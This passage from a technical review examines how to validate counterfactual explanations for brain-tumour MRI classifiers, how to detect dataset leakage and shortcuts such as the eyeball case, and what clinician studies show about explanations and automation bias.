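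For a "no tumour" result, there is a tumour outline to compare with only if the classifier missed a tumour. If brightening part of the missed tumour changes the label, the classifier was probably responding to the right area but too weakly.

A counterfactual image can match the tumour outline well and still reveal little about the classifier. Kelly and colleagues' method takes its location from a similar tumour scan by default, or lets a clinician choose one, so any overlap partly reflects that choice. CX-GAN matched tumour outlines closely without using a classifier.

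### Generators that exaggerate other attributes

Some unwanted changes have no clear location. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), four existing methods added signs of fluid in the lungs to a chest X-ray. Three also changed the patient's apparent race, and the fourth considerably changed the apparent age. Other models predicted the race and age, and they can detect such differences even when a doctor cannot.

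Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (2024), called this problem attribute amplification. They traced it to the use of hard labels in training, which treat each attribute as completely present or absent instead of giving it a probability. A generator that learns from such labels can exaggerate a patient's sex or race while changing the disease.

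Diffusion models can have the same fault for a different reason. Classifier-free guidance, described in the previous section, multiplies the effect of the label by a weight w. If the label also includes the patient's age and sex, the weight strengthens their effects too. The counterfactual for a 70-year-old's brain scan could therefore show a new tumour and also look like the brain of someone older.

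Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, give each group of attributes its own weight:

ε_used = ε_none + Σ w_m × (ε_m − ε_none)

Here, ε_none is the noise predicted without a label, ε_m is the noise predicted from group m alone, and w_m is that group's weight. A developer could use a weight of 3 for the tumour and 1 for age and sex. The researchers report fewer unwanted changes and better reversibility on both photographs and medical images. However, the developer has to decide in advance which attributes should stay the same. A large tumour squeezes the fluid chambers, so holding their size constant would be a mistake.

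To test for amplification, the developer can train a separate model to predict age or sex from real brain scans and compare its predictions before and after the edit. This model can also be wrong, especially on generated images, so a small shift in its predictions is weak evidence.

### Repeat runs and fragile labels

The developer should run the method several times on the same scan with different random starting points, and again after adding slight noise or shifting the scan by one pixel, then compare the edited areas using the Dice coefficient. Kelly and colleagues' method has no random step, so repeated runs on the same scan always give the same edit. It could still fail the test with noise or a shift, because the altered scan may have a different nearest tumour scan and so get a different edit.

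A scan can have many valid counterfactuals, so disagreement between runs is not always a fault. Bender and colleagues reward variety, which they measure as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two changes. The result is 0 if both runs change the same features in the same proportions, and 1 if the changes are unrelated. A method designed to return several alternatives should return much the same set each time. The developer should also compare counterfactuals from different patients, because a generator that turns every scan into nearly the same image, as GANterfactual did in Kelly and colleagues' test, will look very stable.

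Even if an edit is repeatable, small changes to the resulting image can undo the new label. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires that images very close to the counterfactual also get the new label, that the counterfactual be realistic, and that the change follow the most direct route across the decision boundary. None of these conditions is easy to check directly on real images, so the paper uses a substitute from Bender and colleagues.

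Bender and colleagues train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights. They then count how many of the counterfactuals that changed the original classifier's label also change the copy's label. One of their tests uses a classifier that distinguishes benign from malignant tissue in microscope images. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Method | New label | Of these, new label on the copy too | Both, as a share of all images |
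|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% |
| ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% |
| SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% |

Much as it did for X and Y, the ranking reverses when the methods are judged by the share of label changes that carry over to the copy. DiME changed the most labels, but fewer than half of those changes carried over. SCE changed the fewest, and all of them did. A further test simulated a user who knew the correct answers and used the counterfactuals to correct the classifier. The classifier's errors fell by 22% with SCE's images and rose by about 4% with DiME's.

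Bender and colleagues' own method, SCE, searches for counterfactuals using a smoothed copy of the classifier, so a test on another copy probably favours it. A change that alters the original classifier's prediction but not the test copy's may also reveal a real weakness of the original. The developer should still investigate such a change, but a radiologist shouldn't see it as an explanation of what the classifier generally looks for.

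### Anatomy and realism scores

Researchers often measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A trained network summarises each image in two sets as a list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of summaries are. A lower value means that the two sets of images are more alike.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out that counterfactuals tend to get misleadingly good FID scores because they share most of their pixels with the originals. A variant called split FID reduces this problem by comparing the counterfactuals of one half of the images with the originals of the other half. Both versions score a set of images as a whole, so a few anatomically impossible brains can go unnoticed among hundreds of realistic ones.

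Neuroradiologists have to look at individual images. The developer can mix altered scans with real ones and ask the neuroradiologists to mark anything that could not occur in a living brain, such as a mass that crosses the skull. The developer should also show them the neighbouring slices.

### Changing the classifier but not the generator

The developer separates the classifier's influence on an altered scan from the generator's by replacing the classifier and keeping everything else the same, including the original scan, the generator's weights, the random starting noise and the search settings. Any difference between the two altered scans must then come from the classifier.

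Three replacements are particularly useful:

- **A network with random weights.** It has learned nothing about tumours. If the method still adds a convincing tumour, the tumour came from the generator or another part of the method.
- **A network with a planted fault.** The developer adds a small white square to the corner of every tumour slice and trains a classifier on these images. Once she has confirmed that this classifier relies on the square, a faithful counterfactual should add the square to a "no tumour" scan. Bender and colleagues did something similar with photographs of faces, adding a mark like a copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles.
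- **A retrained network of the same design.** If it has learned the same features as the original, the edits should be similar. If they differ greatly, the explanation may depend on accidents of training.

If the edit for the trained classifier has a correlation of 0.9 with the edit for the random network, nearly all of the visible change is due to the generator rather than the classifier. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that the classifier had a large influence. The developer should measure both edits against the generator's rebuilt copy of the scan rather than the original, because rebuilding errors appear in both altered images and would otherwise make the edits look more alike.

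Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, carried out a version of this test on 300 photographs, using one diffusion generator with six trained classifiers and one network with random weights. The random network never assigned an altered image to the target class, so the method had produced no valid counterfactuals for it. Yet five of the trained classifiers recognised the target class in 14–23% of those images, so something other than the random network had introduced it.

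This happened because the method also uses the gradients of another classifier, one that resists adversarial perturbations, to make the images more meaningful. When the researchers removed this robust classifier, the trained classifiers recognised the target class in at most 4% of the random network's images. The size of the changes would hardly have revealed the problem, since the average LPIPS distance was 0.26 for the random network and 0.29–0.38 for the trained ones.

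Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class. This would remove all of the random network's images, but the helper can also influence images that pass this check. When the helper was removed for ConvNeXt, an accurate classifier, the share of images that received a new label fell only from 95% to 83%, but the share in which other trained classifiers recognised the target class fell from 28–54% to 1–20%. Much of what made these images look convincing had therefore come from the helper.

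*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a method that edits a photograph to strengthen whatever a network responds to. As the researchers randomised the weights in more of the network's layers, the edits drifted towards seemingly random targets and then stopped almost entirely.

The test is harder to run on GANterfactual because the developer has to retrain its generator for each replacement classifier. She also needs to train two generators with the same classifier to see how much the edits differ by chance.

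Some methods are designed to work without the classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026), for example, describes a method that learns the differences between healthy people and patients directly from two sets of images, so that a classifier's biases cannot affect the result. This may give a better picture of the disease, but the images would stay the same if the classifier were replaced, so they are not evidence about any particular classifier.

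Passing the randomisation test is not enough, because an adversarial perturbation depends heavily on the classifier's weights and would usually pass easily. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also calls randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient for heatmaps. A developer therefore needs this test to detect changes the generator makes regardless of what the classifier has learned, and the stability checks to detect fragile changes.

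### How realistic the image should be

Researchers disagree about whether an unrealistic counterfactual is a failure. Murtaza wants the altered image to show a doctor what the scan should look like, and criticises methods that make the smallest possible change because their results are often implausible. Väth and colleagues also require the counterfactual to be a realistic example of the target class. They consider an image that changes one classifier's label without belonging to the new class to be an adversarial example.

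Kelly and colleagues reply that a highly realistic image may obscure the evidence the classifier used. Bender and colleagues would likewise rather have a poor image that reveals the right features than a good one that does not. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites research that puts faithfulness before plausibility.

Suppose a classifier labels a scan "tumour" whenever it contains a bright enough patch of any shape. If a realistic generator adds a mass with an irregular rim and swelling around it, the label changes to "tumour". The same happens if a simpler method adds a plain bright square. Both images correctly show a change that alters the label, but only the square shows that the classifier needs neither the rim nor the swelling.

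An auditor looking for faults in the classifier needs to see the square. She still has to check that the change is visible and stable, because she could not tell from an imperceptible pattern which feature the classifier relies on.

A clinician who thinks she can see a faint lesion wants to know whether the classifier would have responded to it. A square does not help her much because it does not look like the lesion. She needs a plausible lesion in that location, at several levels of brightness. But realism makes an image more persuasive even when it is not faithful, so the developer should complete the audit with unrestricted edits before showing realistic ones to clinicians.

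## Using explanations to find shortcuts and data faults

An audit for shortcuts should begin with the dataset. If developers collect or divide the scans badly, a classifier can learn a shortcut and still score well on the test. Developers can find many of these faults without running the network. They can then use explanations to find out which shortcuts the network learned.

### Slices from one patient in both sets

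Yagis and colleagues measured how far a score rises when slices from the same person are in both the training and the test set. In Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, three CNNs learned to distinguish people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. The researchers divided the data either by person or by slice. One of the networks had these accuracies:

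| Dataset | People | Divided by person | Divided by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 66% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 66% | 95% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 47% | 94% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 43% | 98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49% | 95% |

In the random-label test, each person received a label unrelated to their health. The network still scored 95% when the researchers divided the data by slice, presumably because it recognised heads from the training set and repeated their labels. Small datasets made the problem worse. With only 34 people from OASIS, accuracy fell to 54% when the data were divided by person but rose to 99% when divided by slice.

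The effect is probably smaller for brain tumours, which are much easier to see than early Parkinson's disease. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, tested four CNNs on the Figshare collection, which has 3,064 slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. Dividing the data by slice instead of by patient raised balanced accuracy by three to five percentage points. For a ResNet-50 it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, so dividing by slice hid about 70% of the errors. The network misclassified 84 of the 708 meningioma slices when the test patients were new to it, but only 31 when the data were divided by slice. Its confidence also seemed to match its accuracy better, as the average gap shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3.

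It is less clear how much of this came from recognising patients. In a further experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices the same and replaced some training slices with other slices from the test patients. This raised the ResNet-50's balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one part of the data but by 0.2 in another.

Readers often cannot tell how researchers divided their data. According to the review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, few studies that fed slices or patches to CNNs reported keeping each person's images in one set.

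### Duplicates in the public tumour collections

Much research on tumour classification uses the Nickparvar collection, which merges three older datasets (Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H). *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audited a version with 7,023 images. The Emirati system in the first section was also tested on 7,023 images, so its developers presumably used this collection.

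Vangala and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and calculated the correlation between each test image and each training image. They counted pairs with a correlation of 0.98 or more as duplicates. By this measure, 460 of the 1,600 official test images had a duplicate in the official training set. They could trace 201 test images to patients in the Figshare data, and 192 of these came from patients who also had slices in the training set.

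Perceptual hashing, a common way to find duplicate images, reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes. It is unreliable on its own for medical scans, because scans of the same body part look so similar. In a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) used hashing only to find candidates and then compared their pixels. In a newer release of the Nickparvar collection, 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training folder. Ten duplicate pairs had conflicting labels, so at least one label in each pair was wrong.

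The two audits differ on how much the overlap affects the score. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 duplicates from the test set, balanced accuracy hardly changed for most networks. Asare removed duplicates and also every image known to come from a patient in the training set, and accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to 90–92%. But these removals took out nearly all the Figshare images, on which the networks were about 99% accurate, so the remaining images may have been harder. A stable score after removing duplicates is weak evidence that the data are sound, since patients can still overlap and the classes can still come from different sources.

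### Healthy scans from a different source

In Asare's release, 1,620 of the 1,816 "no tumour" images come from Br35H, while most tumour images come from other sources. Anything distinctive about the Br35H images, such as their contrast or how they were resized, therefore helps to predict "no tumour".

Vangala and colleagues measured how closely source and label are linked by training a simple program on facts about each file, such as its size, pixel dimensions and compression settings, but not on the image itself. The program distinguished tumour from no-tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 96.7% for a ResNet-50 and 98.9% for the best network. On the official test set of the chest X-ray collection, the same kind of program did no better than guessing.

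The networks received only resized pixels, so they could not have used the file size. The result shows that a source shortcut was available, but not that they took it. Asare tested the networks more directly by blacking out parts of the test images:

- With the background blacked out, accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points.
- With the brain blacked out, accuracy was only 26–40%, and guessing among the four classes would give 25%.

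This is good evidence that the networks did not depend on marks in the corners of the images. It does not rule out a source shortcut, because differences in contrast and resizing also affect the pixels inside the brain. Asare's software also treated the largest bright area as the brain, which could easily include the skull and eyes.

Li and Oluwadare hid the tumour instead, and their networks still identified its type with a balanced accuracy of about 80–93%. With only the tumour visible, balanced accuracy was 36–48%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. These figures may overstate how much the networks rely on the rest of the image, because they had not been trained on images with large parts missing. The position of the hole could also reveal the type, because pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain.

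Chest X-ray researchers had encountered the source problem earlier. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia classifiers trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, and because the rates differed so much, this would have been a good guide to the diagnosis. A classifier trained on both systems had an area under the curve of 0.93 on new images from those systems but only 0.82 on images from a third.

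In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found similar faults in COVID-19 classifiers trained on positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The area under the curve fell from above 0.99 to below 0.8 on outside data. Heatmaps and generated images suggested that the networks were using text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. Blake and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies of COVID-19 imaging models that found none of them clinically relevant.

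The low-grade glioma collection largely avoids this fault, because its "tumour" and "no tumour" slices come from the same patients and scanners. It can still contain other shortcuts.

### The eyeball case

One such shortcut appears in *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from the Causality in Healthcare AI (CHAI) Hub, a publicly funded research network of six UK universities. The article shows two brain scans that a classifier correctly labelled as cancer. The pixels that ReX identified as sufficient for the label largely coincide with the tumour in one scan but lie over an eyeball in the other.

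The pictures come from Blake and colleagues' study, whose classifier was about 91% accurate on its test data. The accuracy figure could not reveal the problem, because a label counts as correct whether it came from the tumour or from the eye. Blake and colleagues suggest that the sharp edges of the eyes confused the classifier, since tumours often have sharp edges too. Alternatively, the classifier may have used a visible eye as a sign of how low in the head the slice lies, which could help to predict whether it contains tumour.

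ReX showed that the eyeball was sufficient for the classifier's label. The CHAI Hub says the classifier was using the eyeball instead of the tumour, but this claim is slightly too strong because the tumour may have been sufficient too. A developer would have to edit the eye and the tumour separately to find out.

The CHAI Hub describes this as a common flaw that led researchers to use skull stripping, in which software removes the skull and eyes from scans before training. Researchers had already long used it for other kinds of brain analysis. Skull stripping should stop a network from using the eyes, but it may also remove part of a tumour that touches the skull, as meningiomas often do.

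### Testing the suspicion and repairing the classifier

A single explanation like the one over the eyeball is enough to raise a suspicion. To see whether there is a pattern, the developer should collect explanations for many scans, including wrongly labelled ones. She can then edit the suspected feature.

Suppose she selects 100 scans that the classifier correctly labelled "tumour" and that show at least one eye. She makes three edits to each original scan and gets these invented results:

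| Edit | Scans whose label changes to "no tumour" |
|---|---|
| Replace the eyes with eyes from a "no tumour" scan | 24 |
| Replace a similar area of muscle in the same way | 4 |
| Replace the tumour with healthy tissue | 58 |

Replacing the muscle is a control, because the border of any pasted patch might affect the network. Replacing the eyes changed the label on 20 more scans than replacing the muscle did, so the suspicion seems justified. On 42 scans, the label stayed "tumour" even without the tumour. The developer can replace the eyes on those scans as well, to test whether the eyes were causing the label. She should also paste bright eyes into scans labelled "no tumour" and count the false alarms.

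The best repair is usually to collect data in which both classes come from the same scanners and the same levels of the head. If that is impossible, the developer can remove the eyes from every scan. Alternatively, she can swap eyes between tumour and no-tumour scans and add these edited copies to the training data with their original labels, so that the eyes no longer predict the label.

Researchers have begun to use counterfactual images to correct classifiers that rely on shortcuts. In 2025, Amar Kumar and colleagues introduced PRISM, which edits chest X-rays according to written instructions. It can remove a medical device while preserving signs of disease, and the researchers reported that the edited images helped them train more robust classifiers. Image quality matters, however, as Bender and colleagues showed in a test with a simulated user.

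After retraining, the developer should repeat the edits. If the shortcut is gone, replacing the eyes should change the label about as rarely as replacing the muscle. Accuracy on the original test set may fall because the shortcut helped there, so she also needs to test the network on scans from a hospital that supplied no training data.

Scans from a separate test dataset also need to be checked for overlap with the training data. Asare tested six networks on BDNeuro-MRI, a dataset of 5,941 images described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, and found that 72% of its images were near-duplicates of images in the Nickparvar collection. Vangala and colleagues found 83% of the SARTAJ dataset in the Nickparvar collection, so a developer who trains on Nickparvar and tests on SARTAJ is mostly testing on images that were in the training data.

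The networks' accuracies were all within about one percentage point of each other on the Nickparvar test set, but ranged from 78% to 95% on the 1,675 non-duplicate images in the outside test set, BDNeuro-MRI. MedSigLIP, which had the best validation score, had the lowest accuracy on these images. Because so many BDNeuro-MRI images were duplicates, it is doubtful that the remaining ones came from an independent hospital.

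### Asking experts what changed

An eyeball is easy to recognise in a heatmap, but colour, contrast and texture are harder to spot because they can affect the whole image without any one region standing out. Counterfactual images can make changes in these properties visible, although someone still has to identify them and decide whether they are medically relevant.

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. For each classifier, a generator altered photographs of skin to produce similar images that received a different prediction. Dermatologists then compared the images and named the medically meaningful features that had changed.

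The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. But they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and to the photograph's colour balance. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so the same mole could get a different label in another clinic.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, expects the approach to work in radiology too. Neuroradiologists could compare pairs of brain scans and note whether the mass, swelling, fluid chambers or overall contrast had changed. The generator may have changed several features at once, so the developer still has to edit each one separately.

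Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a method that makes this separation easier:

1. The researchers train a classifier for the task.
2. They train a StylEx generator for that classifier.
3. The software finds the individual attributes that affect the classifier most, and produces images in which each one changes.
4. A panel of experts from several fields proposes reasons why each attribute might be related to the label.

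The researchers applied the method to eight prediction tasks, using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some attributes were known signs of disease, and others were plausible signs that doctors had not described before. Others were confounders, which can reflect how people live or receive care instead of the disease itself. For example, one attribute in the photographs of the outside of the eye was thicker eyeliner. Eyeliner is related to sex and age, which can be related to the result of a blood test. Confounders like this are a good reason to include people other than physicians on the panel.

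Lang and Cole-Lewis treat the panel's conclusions as hypotheses for further research, which seems right, since a correlation in the images does not show what causes it. The method may also work less well on brain scans, because StylEx did poorly on them in Rossi and colleagues' comparison.

### Shortcuts that an audit can miss

Experts can only name features they notice. A network might respond to a faint noise pattern from one scanner, and a neuroradiologist could compare both versions of the scan without seeing a difference.

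In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested how well explanations reveal shortcuts that the user does not already suspect. They trained networks to rely on planted signals, then examined them with heatmaps, concept tests and lists of influential training images. These methods were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Heatmaps sometimes also suggested a shortcut that the network did not use. The researchers did not test counterfactual images, which might reveal a blur better. Still, their results are a strong reason to check the data and edit suspected features instead of relying on explanations alone.

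The number of scans examined also limits what an audit can find. Suppose an auditor examines 200 randomly chosen scans and finds no sign of a shortcut. She can be 95% confident that the shortcut affects fewer than about 1.5% of scans, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. In a hospital that takes 10,000 scans a year, up to 150 could still be affected. This limit assumes that she would recognise the shortcut whenever it appeared and that the hospital's scans resemble her sample. A new scanner could introduce a problem that none of the 200 scans contained.

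The developer can estimate how often auditors overlook a shortcut by training several classifiers with different planted faults and asking auditors who don't know the faults to find them. If the auditors find six of ten, then finding no fault in the real classifier justifies only moderate confidence that it has none. They would probably find a smaller share of real faults, because developers tend to plant faults that people can see.

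## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A radiologist has a few minutes to decide whether a classifier's label is wrong, using one scan and perhaps one explanation, whereas a developer can spend weeks editing scans to find out what the classifier responds to. Experiments published by the end of 2026 provide little evidence that explanations help radiologists make this decision. AI advice usually makes clinicians more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong, and heatmaps and written explanations have mostly failed to reduce the harm from wrong advice. Researchers have hardly tested counterfactual images with clinicians.

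### Neurosurgeons grading gliomas

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to real use of a tumour classifier, reported in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024). They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to read 25 MRI scans from the BraTS collection and decide whether each glioma was a glioblastoma (grade 4) or a tumour of grade 2 or 3. A CNN trained for the same task was right on 88% of these scans. For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own grade, then saw the network's prediction and could change their answer, and finally saw a heatmap and could change it again.

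The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which calculates each pixel's effect on the score for many slightly noisy copies of the scan and averages the results. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 methods and chosen SmoothGrad because it best reflected the network's decisions, so their findings are unlikely to be due to an unusually poor heatmap method.

Neurosurgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% when they saw the network's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap, but this further increase was not statistically significant. A neurosurgeon who copied the network's prediction every time would have scored 88%.

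Jin and colleagues also published how often decisions changed, which makes it possible to separate the cases where the network was right from those where it was wrong:

| Neurosurgeon's decision | Correct when the network was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the network was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| With the prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

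After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons changed 44 decisions, always to agree with the network. They corrected 36 mistakes and abandoned eight correct answers. After seeing the heatmap, they changed only 13 more decisions. Where the network was wrong, the heatmap led to three corrections and two new mistakes.

All of the network's errors came from three of the 25 scans, so replacing those three patients could change the figures in the last column considerably. Jin and colleagues question the recorded grade of one of those scans.

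The neurosurgeons' comments help explain why the heatmaps had so little effect. As Ghassemi and colleagues had warned, the colours did not show what the network had found in the marked areas, or why it mattered for the grade. One neurosurgeon wondered whether the highlighting in one area meant dead tissue, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue had no colour.

The neurosurgeons also rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. One heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while the heatmap for the scan with the disputed grade, where the network's prediction was counted as wrong, averaged 6.7. A doctor who accepted only predictions with plausible heatmaps would have rejected the correct prediction and accepted the one counted as wrong.

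Two-thirds of the participants wanted to see the heatmap for fewer than 30% of the scans. They asked for it more often when they disagreed with the prediction, which is a sensible way to save time. But in 39 decisions the neurosurgeon and the network made the same mistake from the start, and a doctor who looks at explanations only after a disagreement would not look at the explanation in those cases.

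The experiment was an online survey, and the participants knew nothing about the patients except what the scans showed. No radiologists took part. The neurosurgeons always saw the heatmap after the prediction, when they had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

### Accuracy, confidence, trust and the rejection of wrong advice

Studies of explanations often treat four outcomes as if they were the same:

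- **Accuracy** is the share of the clinician's final decisions that are right.
- **Confidence** is how sure the clinician is about a particular decision or prediction.
- **Trust** is the clinician's general willingness to rely on the system.
- **The rejection rate** is the share of wrong AI labels that the clinician overrules.

Only the rejection rate measures oversight, because it covers the cases where the classifier is wrong. A clinician can be accurate just by copying an accurate classifier. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, seeing the classifier's prediction led to a net gain of 28 correct decisions, with 36 more when the classifier was right and eight fewer when it was wrong. Average accuracy will usually rise if the classifier is right often enough, even if clinicians get worse at noticing its mistakes.

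Trust can rise for reasons unrelated to individual scans. In Jin and colleagues' study, participants' average trust in the network was 5.3 out of 10 before they knew anything about it, and 6.7 after they saw its test results but before they read any scans. After they used it with heatmaps on 25 scans, the average was 6.6. Greater confidence helps only if it is greater for correct labels than for wrong ones.

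Studies should report the rejection rate for wrong labels alongside the share of correct labels that the clinician overrules. A clinician who overruled everything would reject every wrong label, but the classifier would be useless to her. The AI Act requires providers to help users remain aware of automation bias, and researchers can use the two rates together to tell whether that awareness makes any difference.

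Many studies cannot provide either figure. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice, which it lists as a limitation. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025) evaluated heatmaps for prostate cancer by their usefulness and acceptance. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated how plausible glioma heatmaps looked. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

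### What counterfactual images have changed so far

Cohen and colleagues tested latent shift, their method for animating the change from a scan to its counterfactual, in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023). Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 positive predictions, half of them false alarms, covering six findings such as a mass or fluid around the lungs. They saw each prediction once with three kinds of heatmap and once with a counterfactual animation, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the prediction was right.

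Ideally, an explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false alarms. Compared with the heatmaps, the counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Confidence in false alarms also rose, by 0.04 points, but this change was not significant (p = 0.57). The radiologists therefore became slightly more willing to believe the classifier's correct predictions, but no better at spotting its false alarms, a task the paper describes as challenging.

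The results for masses were more encouraging. Confidence rose by 0.25 points for real masses and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. The classifier sometimes reported a mass when it had detected a port, a device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs. The animation shrank the port, which made the mistake obvious. A similar animation might reveal that a brain tumour classifier is responding to an eyeball. But masses were one of six findings, and with that many comparisons, one or two could look promising by chance.

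Two readers are far too few to represent radiologists in general. They also did not make a diagnosis, so the experiment measured their confidence in a prediction rather than their decisions to overrule it. It included no negative predictions, so it did not test whether counterfactuals help readers catch missed tumours, the errors for which they might be most useful.

The other favourable evidence comes from people without medical expertise. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 participants to see counterfactuals from GANterfactual, heatmaps from LIME, or heatmaps from another method. Those who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding and reported more trust and satisfaction. The comparison is well designed, but a person can understand and like an explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

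*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports how experts convened by the UK regulator, the MHRA, reacted to counterfactuals for a program that predicts heart attacks from medical records. The experts found the original display overwhelming. A simplified version was easier to interpret, but the clinicians thought it would still take too long to use in practice. They also objected that some of the features changed in a counterfactual, such as age, are ones a patient cannot change. This matters much less for checking a classifier, such as one that reads brain scans, than for advising a patient, but the objection about time applies to both uses.

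### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias can affect specialists as well as beginners. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for suspicion of cancer. Twelve of the 40 cases came with a deliberately wrong suggestion attributed to an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating for 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right, but for 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

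In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from this effect. Malcom and Smith describe the study for the University of Michigan in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, each participant worked through nine written cases, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

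Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features of the chest X-ray, such as low bone density, which gave an attentive clinician a visible reason to distrust the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points. Three of the figures come from Malcom and Smith, and the one for the biased model with heatmaps comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

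| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points that the clinicians lost when using the biased model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is probably the best evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, because the experiment was large and randomised and the heatmaps did reveal the fault.

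An average can easily hide this problem. Using the same figures, suppose a hospital's model behaves like the accurate one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%. With heatmaps, average accuracy would rise by about three percentage points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1), even though accuracy for one patient in ten would fall by about nine points. The average gain would disappear only if the bias affected about a third of patients.

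Another experiment, by Drew Prinster and colleagues in 2024, compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray, much as a prototype network would show.

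When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and those who saw examples 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that was not significant. Averaged over all eight X-rays, accuracy was about 75% with boxes and 70% with examples, but physicians who saw boxes still accepted most of the wrong advice. They also agreed with the AI faster, whether or not it was right. The two groups' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly, so asking users which explanation they prefer might not have revealed the effect.

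Every physician in that experiment saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether either type is better than none. Radiologists prepared the explanations to imitate those of a very good system, and real ones could be less convincing. Paul Yi, a senior author, warned in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists need to stay mindful of their own training because AI is not always right.

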